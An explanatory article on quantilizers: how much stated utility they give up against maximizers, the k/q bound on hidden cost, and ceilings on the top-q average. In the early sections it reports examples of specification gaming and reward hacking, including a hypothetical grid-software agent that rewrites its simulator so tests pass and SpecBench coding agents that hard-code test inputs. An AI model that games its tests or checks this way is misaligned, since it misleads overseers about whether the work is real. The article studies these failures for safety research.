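# How much expected utility a quantilizer gives up compared with a maximizer

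## What a quantilizer does and what it is compared with

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks its possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, instead of taking the best one as a maximizer would. The fraction is measured by probability under a distribution over actions that the designers trust, usually one that describes what people ordinarily do. The quantilizer might sample from the best tenth of that distribution, or the best hundredth. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the rule in 2015 for artificial agents whose instructions leave out things their designers care about. Picking at random among good actions usually yields less expected utility than picking the best one, and how much less depends on the fraction and the distribution.

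### Maximizing an incomplete utility function

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble with a 30% chance of 10 units of utility, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A maximizer is an agent that always does this.

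Maximizing expected utility is hard to fault if the utility function covers everything that matters, but designers seldom manage to write all of that down. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's proposal, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose utility function doesn't include market crashes. A maximizer will set off a crash if doing so makes even slightly more money than any other strategy.

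Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that scarcity makes the things omitted from an objective get worse rather than stay as they were. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, include only some of them in the agent's objective, and assume that the attributes compete for limited resources. Moving resources from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one would increase the mentioned one, so if the optimizer settles anywhere, it settles where the unmentioned attributes are at their lowest possible level. In their example, a recommender system affects four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), and its designers reward only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly. The same eventual loss occurs whichever pair of attributes the designers reward.

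*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards fewer outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then rewrites the simulator to keep the tests passing. This improves its score but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

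Their general result is similar. A sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. The assumptions are strong. In the main theorem, the value of each outcome is statistically independent of every other, so nothing the agent learns about one outcome helps it judge a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this for clusters of outcomes. They also prove that, with a suitable objective, an agent that optimizes only weakly and stays close to an uninformed baseline can do better than the baseline. A quantilizer also stays close to a baseline, but by a different method.

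Tests of current coding agents support part of this worry. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel, along with visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and at the 90th percentile the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. Some of the gap probably comes from agents failing to make the whole program work rather than from gaming the tests.

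The stated utility U(a) is the expected utility the agent computes for an action a. The hidden cost c(a) is an unknown, nonnegative harm that U(a) omits. True utility is U(a) − c(a), but a maximizer considers only U(a).

### How a quantilizer chooses

Besides the utility function, the designers of a quantilizer choose a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability γ(a), and a quantile fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. MIRI suggests weighting actions in the base distribution by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer ranks actions by stated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that part in the original proportions.

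The base distribution may contain bad actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is safe enough to pick from blindly, whereas an agent that optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples. The relevant quantity is the base cost k, the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the assumption behind a small k when the base distribution comes from human demonstrations: a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions, but must then show it in the demonstrations. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from in general and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

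An agent can take one of ten actions, each with base probability 0.1, whose stated utilities are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If it samples from the base distribution, it averages 5.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps the actions worth 9 and 10, takes each with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and averages 9.5. A maximizer gets 10.

With q = 0.25 the cut falls in the middle of an action. The top two actions use up 0.2 of the base probability, and the remaining 0.05 has to come from the action worth 8. The quantilizer therefore takes the top two with probability 0.4 each and the third with probability 0.2, for an average of 9.2. Several actions can also tie at the cut. To cover every case, let the threshold t be the highest stated utility such that the actions worth t or more have a total base probability of at least q. Let H be the base probability of all actions worth strictly more than t,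 and T that of all actions worth exactly t. The quantilizer takes action a with probability

- γ(a)/q, if U(a) > t;
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − H)/T, if U(a) = t;
- 0, if U(a) < t.

The first line contributes H/q and the second (q − H)/q, so the probabilities sum to 1. Because (q − H)/T never exceeds 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution, and this cap produces the limit on hidden cost.

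The second line shares the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, as does *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Carey instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and applies the cutoff to that order. Both rules give the same average stated utility, since tied actions are worth the same, but the expected hidden cost can differ. Suppose, at q = 0.25, that the action worth 7 were worth 8, and that one of the two actions now worth 8 had a hidden cost of 10. Proportional sharing gives each of them a probability of 0.1, so the expected cost is 1. Under an arbitrary order, whichever comes first gets the whole 0.2, so the expected cost is either 2 or 0.

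### Where the idea came from

Taylor developed the rule from an example in an earlier forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying ordinary ones. The machine must avoid strange edge cases that its training examples never covered, so Taylor compared its distribution over burritos with that of ordinary burrito-making. If the machine makes no particular burrito much more probable than ordinary burrito-making does, its expected harm cannot be many times greater either, whatever the harm is. Taylor measured the departure from the ordinary distribution in "bits of unnaturalness", the logarithm of the largest factor by which any burrito's probability rises. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 can raise a probability at most fourfold, which is two bits.

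Two posts specifically about quantilizers followed, on 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization*. The first presented them as maximizing expected utility under a conservative limit on cost, and the second as a way around Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", was part of a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, according to *AAAI Workshop* in the computer-science bibliography dblp.

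"Limited optimization" meant getting more out of an agent than imitation would give, without seeking the best conceivable strategy. MIRI's example is a system tasked with curing cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. That plan might score highly under a crude objective, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if it has very little probability under the base distribution.

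MIRI also described quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that meets a minimum expected utility. A weakness of plain satisficing is that an agent can meet the minimum by building a maximizer and handing it the job. A quantilizer would seldom do this if such handovers are rare in the base distribution. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, although Carey trained approximate versions on three simulated tasks.

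### Two maximizers and two shortfalls

"What a maximizer would get" is ambiguous. It can mean the stated utility of the best action that the base distribution can produce (one with γ(a) > 0), or of the best action overall, including actions the base distribution never takes. Carey points out that a quantilizer tends towards the best action within the base distribution's range as q shrinks to zero. With finitely many actions, it always picks the best action in that range once q is small enough. In the ten-action example, a quantilizer with q of 0.1 or less always picks the action worth 10. A quantilizer never picks an action outside the base distribution's range, whatever the value of q.

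The shortfall is the maximizer's stated utility minus the quantilizer's, so it also has two values. If we add an eleventh action with a stated utility of 50 and a base probability of zero, the quantilizer still averages 9.5 at q = 0.2. Its shortfall is 0.5 against the best action the base distribution can produce and 40.5 against the best of all eleven actions. The designers can shrink the 0.5 by lowering q, but they can recover the other 40 only by changing the base distribution.

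The eleventh action is excluded because its hidden cost could be 10 or ten million without changing k, since the base distribution never takes it. Carey proves that if we know only the average hidden cost over the base distribution, a strategy that gives such an action any probability could perform arbitrarily badly.

If the base distribution gives every action a nonzero probability, the two maximizers are the same, but the quantilizer may still rarely take the best action. If the action worth 50 had a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would take it about once in 200,000 choices.

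### A hidden cost on the best action

If none of the original ten actions does hidden harm, the quantilizer is just a slightly worse maximizer. If the action worth 10 does hidden harm of 20 and the other nine do none, the harmful action has probability 0.1 under the base distribution, 0.5 under the quantilizer with q = 0.2, and 1 under the maximizer.

| Agent | Average stated utility | Expected hidden cost | True utility |
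|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base distribution | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Compared with the maximizer, the quantilizer gives up half a unit of stated utility and avoids 10 units of hidden cost. It still does worse than a copy of the base distribution, because it gains 4 units of stated utility over the copy but incurs 8 more units of cost. If the same cost were attached to the action worth 1 instead, the quantilizer would never incur it, and the true utilities would be 3.5 for the copy, 9.5 for the quantilizer and 10 for the maximizer.

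The designers do not know which of these situations they are in, but they still have to set q. To choose it, they need to know how much hidden cost a given q can allow and how much stated utility it gives up.

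## How the quantile fraction limits hidden cost, and how loose the limit is

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is the expected cost of the base distribution and q is the quantile fraction. With q = 0.1, according to MIRI, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The limit holds for every nonnegative cost function, so the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

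### Deriving the limit

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The proof starts from the probability cap, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The sampling rule satisfies this cap because H + T is at least q by the definition of t, so the extra factor at the threshold, (q − H)/T, is at most 1.

Now multiply both sides of the cap by c(a) and add up over all actions:

- Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a) = k/q.

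Multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it, which is why the proof needs costs that are never negative.

The same argument limits the probability of any kind of disaster. Let c(a) be 1 for the actions that would cause the disaster and 0 for the rest. The expected cost is the probability of the disaster, and the quantilizer can raise it by at most a factor of 1/q. If people would cause the disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in 10,000.

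Without further assumptions, k/q is the lowest limit that anyone can prove. In the ten-action example, a hidden cost of 20 on the action worth 10 gave a base cost of 2 and, at q = 0.2, an expected cost of 10 for the quantilizer, which exactly equals the limit of 2/0.2.

### Why the guarantee requires the cap

A rule that exceeds the cap on even one action cannot guarantee k/q for all cost functions. Suppose a rule takes some action b with probability P(b) > γ(b)/q, where γ(b) is positive, and the cost function is 1/γ(b) on b and zero elsewhere. The base cost is γ(b) × 1/γ(b) = 1, so the guarantee would require an expected cost of at most 1/q. But the rule's expected cost is P(b)/γ(b), which is more than 1/q. If γ(b) is zero, as for the eleventh action in the earlier example, no multiple of k limits the rule's expected cost.

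For example, a rule that takes the action worth 10 with probability 0.6 and the action worth 9 with probability 0.4 averages 9.6, slightly better than the 9.5 of a quantilizer with q = 0.2. If the action worth 10 has a hidden cost of 10, so that k = 1, the quantilizer's expected cost is 5 and this rule's is 6.

The tightest limit a rule can guarantee is therefore k times its largest ratio of P(a) to γ(a). Sampling from the base distribution gives a ratio of 1. The maximizer in the ten-action example has a ratio of 10, and a maximizer whose best action has a base probability of one in a million has a ratio of a million. No rule with a ratio of at most 1/q obtains more stated utility than the quantilizer.

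This converse depends on allowing every cost function, including one that assigns cost only to the action the rule favours. Designers who could rule out such functions could exceed the cap and still keep expected cost below k/q.

### The exact multiplier

The actual cost is often far below the limit. Let s be the share of the base cost k that comes from the top fraction q of the base distribution. (If the cutoff falls among tied actions, (q − H)/T of their cost counts toward s.) The quantilizer takes only the actions in that fraction, 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected cost is sk/q. The exact multiplier, s/q, equals the average cost within the top fraction divided by the average cost overall.

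The table shows this calculation for three ways of spreading a base cost of 2 over the ten actions, with q = 0.2. Copying the base distribution gives a true utility of 3.5 in every row.

| Hidden cost | Share s | Multiplier s/q | Quantilizer's expected cost | Quantilizer's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on each of the actions worth 9 and 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 2 on every action | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
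| 3 on each of the five worst actions, 1 on each of the five best | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

The multiplier is 1/q if all the cost lies in the top fraction q of actions, 1 if cost is unrelated to stated utility, and less than 1 if actions with higher stated utility tend to be safer.

A cost that merely rises with stated utility doesn't bring the multiplier close to 1/q. If the cost of each of the ten actions is proportional to its stated utility, the multiplier is 9.5/5.5, or about 1.7. For a continuous range of actions with cost proportional to percentile rank, the multiplier is 2 − q, which stays below 2 however small q is. Even if cost rises with the ninth power of the rank, the multiplier at q = 0.01 is only 9.6, while the limit is 100.

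A quantilizer's worst expected cost also depends on how unevenly the base distribution spreads its cost. Under the probability cap, the worst a quantilizer can do is draw only from the costliest fraction q of the base distribution, so its expected cost can't exceed the average cost within that fraction. If costs follow an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become rare, that average is k(1 + ln(1/q)), or 5.6k at q = 0.01. Under a power law, where the chance of a cost above x falls in proportion to x^−a, it is k × q^(−1/a), which at the same q gives 6.3k for a = 2.5 and 46k for a = 1.2. The average reaches the limit k/q, here 100k, only if all of the cost sits in one hundredth of the base distribution or less. Designers who know something about this spread, such as the average squared cost, can therefore prove a tighter limit than k/q.

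### Where a stated utility is likely to go wrong

The usual argument for quantilizing is that a stated utility tracks the true one well enough among ordinary actions and diverges from it mainly at the extreme. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language model training. Early on, high-scoring outputs are usually better, but later training pushes the model towards unfamiliar outputs, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

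El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation algorithm and a user who gets addicted to what it shows. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated the addiction. The measure's correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8, but the version with the highest score, 61,099, gave the user a real satisfaction of only 986. The best version gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about practice.

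The limit is exact if the stated utility fails only at the extreme. Suppose that all the hidden cost lies on the highest-ranked actions, which have a total base probability of one in a million, and that each costs 1,000. For any q of one in a million or more, the top fraction contains all of the cost, so s = 1 and the multiplier is exactly 1/q. Halving q then doubles the expected cost, but the designers are protected because the base cost k is only 0.001. Even with q = 0.01, the expected cost is 0.1, whereas a maximizer incurs the full 1,000.

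The multiplier can also be below 1 for a large q and above 1 for a small one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 0.49 each, with acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48, respectively. The third has a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of only 0.4, but spurious features give it the highest reward, 0.64. Reward and acceptability are still positively correlated under the base distribution.

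The limit applies to any nonnegative quantity, so we can define cost as 1 minus acceptability, which gives a base cost of 0.257. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 mostly takes the output with an acceptability of 0.9, and its expected cost is 0.12, about 0.5 times the base cost. With q = 0.02, it always takes the rare bad output, and its expected cost is 2.3 times the base cost. This is far below the limit of 50 times because the ordinary outputs are also imperfect and account for most of the base cost.

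El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems cover the same kind of selection. They describe how the true goal changes when options are ranked by a measure and a smaller and smaller top fraction is kept. The measure is the true goal plus a discrepancy, which is independent of the goal in most of their results. When both are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the true goal. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, the improvement stops at some point. When the discrepancy follows a power law, the true goal rises at first but then drops sharply, back to the average it would have with no selection.

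In the exponential and power-law cases, the discrepancy is never negative, so it is a hidden cost in the sense used here. The power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot has a = 2.5, for which the multiplier at q = 0.01 cannot exceed 6.3. A quantilizer can therefore lose its advantage over the base distribution while its multiplier is still far below 1/q. The selected actions have high stated utility mostly because of the discrepancy, so they have little true utility for the cost to offset.

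One proposed rule of thumb bases how selective one can safely be on the correlation between the measure and the goal. If the correlation is 0.9, one should keep at least about the top half, and even at 0.99 one should keep at least the top 14%. This seems too strict as general advice, because it comes from cases where the goal has a limited range. In a plotted example where the goal follows a power law, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million, although the rule would have put the danger at about one in 256.

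*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives similar results for an agent that picks at random among all actions whose stated utility is above a threshold. If the error in stated utility is independent of true utility and heavy-tailed enough (extreme errors are not very rare), raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to the base average. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and true utility has no upper bound, average true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

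They then examined the scores that two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to sampled text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An adversarial search found text with a higher score, but a language model would produce it with a probability of only about 10^−582. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this probability to at most about 10^−580, so in practice it would never choose that text.

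Light tails are less reassuring if the errors depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues think they probably do, partly because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true utility, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause. If the stated utility is exact for very good and very bad actions but has large errors for mediocre ones, the highest-ranked actions are nearly all mediocre ones whose utility is overstated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and give an example of over-optimization with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the discrepancy has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest, and the true goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. This is consistent with the k/q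 limit, which also grows without bound as q shrinks.

Failures can also occur away from the extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed scores for the same small set of outputs. The first overrates rare, poor outputs. Drawing more outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one initially raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as a single bad output is selected more often. The second score has its largest error on an output that is already common. Under this score, even an optimizer confined to a narrow family of policies ends up with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

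When a quantilizer overrates a common action, the multiplier is low but the base cost is high. If the action has a base probability of 0.5, the quantilizer can take it at most twice as often as the base distribution does, whatever the value of q. But the base distribution already incurs the action's cost half the time, so the harm may be serious even with a multiplier of 2.

Designers could estimate the multiplier if they could audit the true utility of some actions. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a measurement of this kind for language-model outputs, which estimates how true utility varies with an output's rank in a fixed pool of candidates. Like the multiplier, this measurement depends only on the ranking of scores, not their scale. An audit can find a cost that builds up gradually across the top tenth of the ranking, but it would probably miss a disaster that makes up a millionth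 of the base distribution.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Doing so would require knowing the tail of the discrepancy, and therefore having a mathematical description of the true goal, which the designers lack. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their argument is a good reason not to count on a multiplier below 1/q. The k/q limit holds for any tail, but it requires a value for k.

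### When the base cost is unknown or large

The limit is relative to the hidden harm that ordinary behaviour does. If that harm is small, ten times as much may be acceptable, but if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, k/q can be very large. The proof does not show that any actual set of demonstrations meets Carey's condition that they include whatever the instructions leave out.

Estimating k from a sample is hardest when the cost is rare and severe. Suppose one action in a million does harm of 10 million, and the rest do none. Then k is 10, but a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions has a 99% chance of containing no harmful action, which would give an estimate of zero. At q = 0.01, the true limit on the quantilizer's expected cost is 1,000. Marklund and colleagues argue that random behaviour is safe because serious damage takes skill. That would support a small k for a base distribution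 of random actions, but it is weaker support for a small k when the base distribution consists of skilled human actions, which is the kind that makes a quantilizer useful.

A trained system may not satisfy the cap. Carey notes that a quantilizer learned from demonstrations is trained only on samples from the base distribution and only approximates the sampling rule. It may therefore give some probability to actions that the base distribution never produces, and k does not limit the cost of those actions.

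Taylor also raised a worry about "butterfly effects", where small actions can have enormous consequences through long chains of events. People can't foresee whether these consequences will be good or bad, so the two may roughly cancel out on average. But a superintelligent agent might be able to predict them, and it would then estimate that many ordinary actions have extremely high or extremely low expected utility. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that quantilizers behave poorly in this situation.

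The hidden cost counts harms but not the benefits that offset them. Suppose that five of the ten actions in the example lead to a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other five to a hidden benefit of 1,000. These cancel out for a copy of the base distribution, so its true utility is still 5.5. But a hidden cost cannot be negative, so the beneficial actions have a hidden cost of zero and the base cost is 500. At q = 0.2 the limit is 2,500, which is useless because no action does more than 1,000 of harm.

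If the actions worth 9 and 10 are both among the harmful ones, the quantilizer's true utility is 9.5 − 1,000 = −990.5, because it has excluded the beneficial actions that would have offset the harm. If they are both beneficial, it gains 1,000 instead, and if the hidden effects are unrelated to stated utility, they cancel out on average. To rely on that cancellation, the designers would need to know that the two are unrelated, which they can't learn from k. Carey proves a version of the limit that allows for hidden benefits up to a known ceiling, but the guarantee weakens as the ceiling rises. Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

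## The highest utility a given quantile fraction allows

The probability cap that limits a quantilizer's hidden cost also limits how much stated utility any rule can obtain. The most any rule can obtain under the cap is the top-q average, which is the mean stated utility of the best fraction q of the base distribution, and the quantilizer obtains it. The top-q average depends on the base distribution, but the mean or the standard deviation is enough to put a ceiling on it.

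### Why no rule under the cap does better

An agent has a total probability of 1 to distribute among actions, and under the cap it can give action a at most γ(a)/q. It gets the most stated utility by following the quantilizer's rule, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

To prove that nothing beats it, let P be any rule that obeys the cap, Q the quantilizer's rule and t its threshold. The quantilizer's advantage in stated utility is

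- Σ Q(a)U(a) − Σ P(a)U(a) = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − t).

Subtracting t makes no difference because Q and P both sum to 1. No term on the right is negative. Where U(a) > t, Q(a) is at the cap, so Q(a) ≥ P(a) and the term is at least zero. Where U(a) < t, the quantilizer never takes the action, so neither factor is positive and the term is at least zero. Where U(a) = t, the term is zero. A rule can therefore match the quantilizer's expected utility only if it gives every action above or below the threshold the same probability as the quantilizer does, though it may divide probability differently among actions tied at the threshold.

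Carey credits the result to Taylor and applies it to an arbitrary rule by finding the rule's largest ratio of P(a) to γ(a), then comparing the rule with the quantilizer whose 1/q equals that ratio. For example, an agent that takes the best of the ten actions half the time and otherwise samples from the base distribution has an average utility of 7.75. Its largest ratio is 5.5, for the action worth 10. A quantilizer with q = 1/5.5 has the same limit on hidden cost and averages 9.55.

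### The top-q average in finance

Risk managers use the same calculation for losses. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only a given share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in those cases. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, write it as an integral of the quantile function. For stated utility, let u(p) be the value that a share p of the base distribution does not exceed. Then

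- top-q average = (1/q) × ∫ u(p) dp, with p running from 1 − q to 1.

The quantilizer's expected utility is the conditional value-at-risk at level 1 − q, with utility in place of loss. Conditional value-at-risk averages the upper tail, which contains the worst outcomes for an investor but the best for the quantilizer. The quantilizer's threshold t corresponds to value-at-risk.

In the ten-action example with q = 0.25, the integral covers a width of 0.05 at a utility of 8, 0.1 at 9 and 0.1 at 10. Its value is 2.3, and dividing by 0.25 gives 9.2, as before. The integral works without a special rule when the cutoff falls partway through an action. Averaging all the actions worth t or more would give 9, which is too low.

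*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives conditional value-at-risk by the same procedure a quantilizer uses. An adversary wants to maximize expected cost but can raise the probability of each outcome only by a limited factor. The adversary's best plan is to start with the costliest outcome and raise each one's probability to the limit in turn, giving the last one only the probability that remains.

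Norton and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't require the threshold:

- top-q average = the minimum, over all numbers x, of x + (1/q) × Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − x, 0).

Setting x = t gives the minimum, but any x gives a valid ceiling, so designers who cannot locate the threshold can guess. With q = 0.2 in the ten-action example, x = 5 gives a ceiling of 12.5 and x = 9 gives the exact value, 9.5.

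### Ceilings from the mean, the spread and the tail

If stated utility is never negative, setting x = 0 in the formula above shows that a quantilizer's expected utility is at most mean/q, where the mean is the base distribution's average utility. This is the k/q limit with utility in place of cost. The quantilizer reaches this limit when every action outside the top fraction q has zero utility. For example, if one action in 100 has a utility of 100 and the rest have zero, the mean is 1 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets an expected utility of 100.

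For most base distributions the ceiling is far too high. In the ten-action example with q = 0.2 it is 27.5, although no action is worth more than 10. The ceiling also depends on the utility scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 100 to every action's utility changes none of the agent's choices and raises its average from 9.5 to 109.5, but it raises the ceiling to 527.5. Measuring utility from the worst action lowers the original ceiling only slightly, to 23.5.

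The standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread around the mean, gives a ceiling that does not depend on the zero. Let μ be the mean and D the amount by which the top-q average exceeds it. The other 1 − q of the base distribution must then average qD/(1 − q) below the mean. The gap between these two groups alone produces a variance of

- q × D² + (1 − q) × (qD/(1 − q))² = D² × q/(1 − q).

The total variance σ² cannot be smaller than this, so D ≤ σ√((1 − q)/q), and the quantilizer's expected utility is at most μ + σ√((1 − q)/q). In the ten-action example, σ is about 2.87, so this bound is about 11.2 at q = 0.2.

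A base distribution attains this ceiling only if a share q of it has utility exactly μ + σ√((1 − q)/q) and the rest has utility exactly μ − σ√(q/(1 − q)). *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the same two-valued distribution as the extreme case for value-at-risk. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the value-at-risk formula to work by Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and their colleagues in the early 2000s, and credits Zymler and colleagues (2013) with finding that conditional value-at-risk has the same worst case. The formula is still used in portfolio management, for instance in *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026).

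Designers can get a lower ceiling at small q if very high utilities are as rare as they are under a normal curve, or rarer. The exact condition is that the base average of e^(λ(U − μ)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every positive λ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the normal curve used for comparison, which may have to be larger than that of the base distribution itself. Then

- e^(λD) ≤ Σ Q(a)e^(λ(U(a) − μ)) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)e^(λ(U(a) − μ)) ≤ (1/q) × e^(λ²σ²/2).

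The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The second follows from the probability cap, and the third follows from the assumption about the tail. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives D ≤ ln(1/q)/λ + λσ²/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln(1/q))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(1/q)).

When q is below 1, no base distribution reaches this ceiling exactly, because the second inequality includes actions that the quantilizer never takes. With a normal base distribution, the quantilizer's gain over the mean is 12% less than the ceiling allows at q = 0.01 and 6% less at q = 0.000001.

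*An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (Pinelis, 2013) places these quantities in a single ordered family. The threshold is the lowest, conditional value-at-risk lies above it, and the ceiling from exponentials is the highest. Even so, the ceiling from exponentials is much lower than the standard-deviation ceiling when q is small, because it uses information about the whole upper tail.

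### How far the ceilings overstate the utility

For a normal base distribution, the top-q average is exactly φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q and φ(z) is the standard normal density at z. The table compares this with the three ceilings, all in standard deviations above the mean. The mean/q column also depends on the mean, so it assumes a mean of 4σ, at which a normal variable has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being negative.

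| q | Ceiling from mean/q | Ceiling from the standard deviation | Ceiling from a normal-like tail | Exact value for a normal base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 1.755 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 9.95 | 3.03 | 2.665 |
| 0.001 | 3,996 | 31.6 | 3.72 | 3.367 |

Knowing the general shape of the distribution doesn't help much at small q. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) gives ceilings of 2.24σ at q = 0.1 and 7.07σ at q = 0.01 for distributions that are symmetric about the mean. If the distribution also has a single peak, the ceilings drop to 2.11σ and 6.67σ. These are slightly lower than the ceiling for a normal-like tail at q = 0.1, but more than twice as high at q = 0.01.

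The looser ceilings are also a poor guide to how much expected utility designers gain by lowering q. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the standard-deviation ceiling by 6.95σ, but a different base distribution reaches the ceiling at each value of q. The distribution that reaches 3.00σ at q = 0.1 has a tenth of its probability at that value and none above it, so lowering q gains nothing. The distribution that reaches 9.95σ at q = 0.01 yields only 0.90σ at q = 0.1, so lowering q gains 9.05σ. For a normal base distribution, the gain is 0.91σ.

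Overestimating hidden cost makes designers more careful than they need to be, but overestimating utility is riskier because it can lead them to accept a much higher limit on hidden cost for utility the quantilizer won't obtain.

### Diminishing returns

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on hidden cost from 10k to 100k but, with a normal base distribution, raises expected utility by only 0.91σ. The first tenfold increase in the limit, from copying the base distribution (q = 1) to q = 0.1, adds 1.755σ, and the increase from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 adds 0.70σ.

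The marginal return from raising the cap 1/q never increases as the cap rises, whatever the base distribution. A small increase in the cap raises the top-q average by the size of the increase times Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − t, 0), the average excess of utility over the threshold t. As q shrinks, the threshold never falls, so the average excess never rises. *Worst-case sensitivity* gives an equivalent rate for costs, equal to q times the difference between conditional value-at-risk and value-at-risk. In the ten-action example, raising 1/q from 1 to 5 adds 4 units of utility, raising it from 5 to 10 adds half a unit, and raising it further adds nothing.

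Returns diminish more slowly if very good actions are more common. Norton and colleagues' formulas imply that for an exponential base distribution, the top-q average is σ ln(1/q) above the mean, so every tenfold increase in the cap on hidden cost adds 2.30σ. For a power law with a = 2.5, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 4.2σ, and the next tenfold reduction adds more still. But even under this power law, the top-q average grows only about 2.5-fold for each tenfold increase in the cap.

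### The comparison with an optimizer that has few bits of output

In a November 2021 forum post, listed on LessWrong as "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", the user itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer performs about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits. The limit is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q of one in a million.

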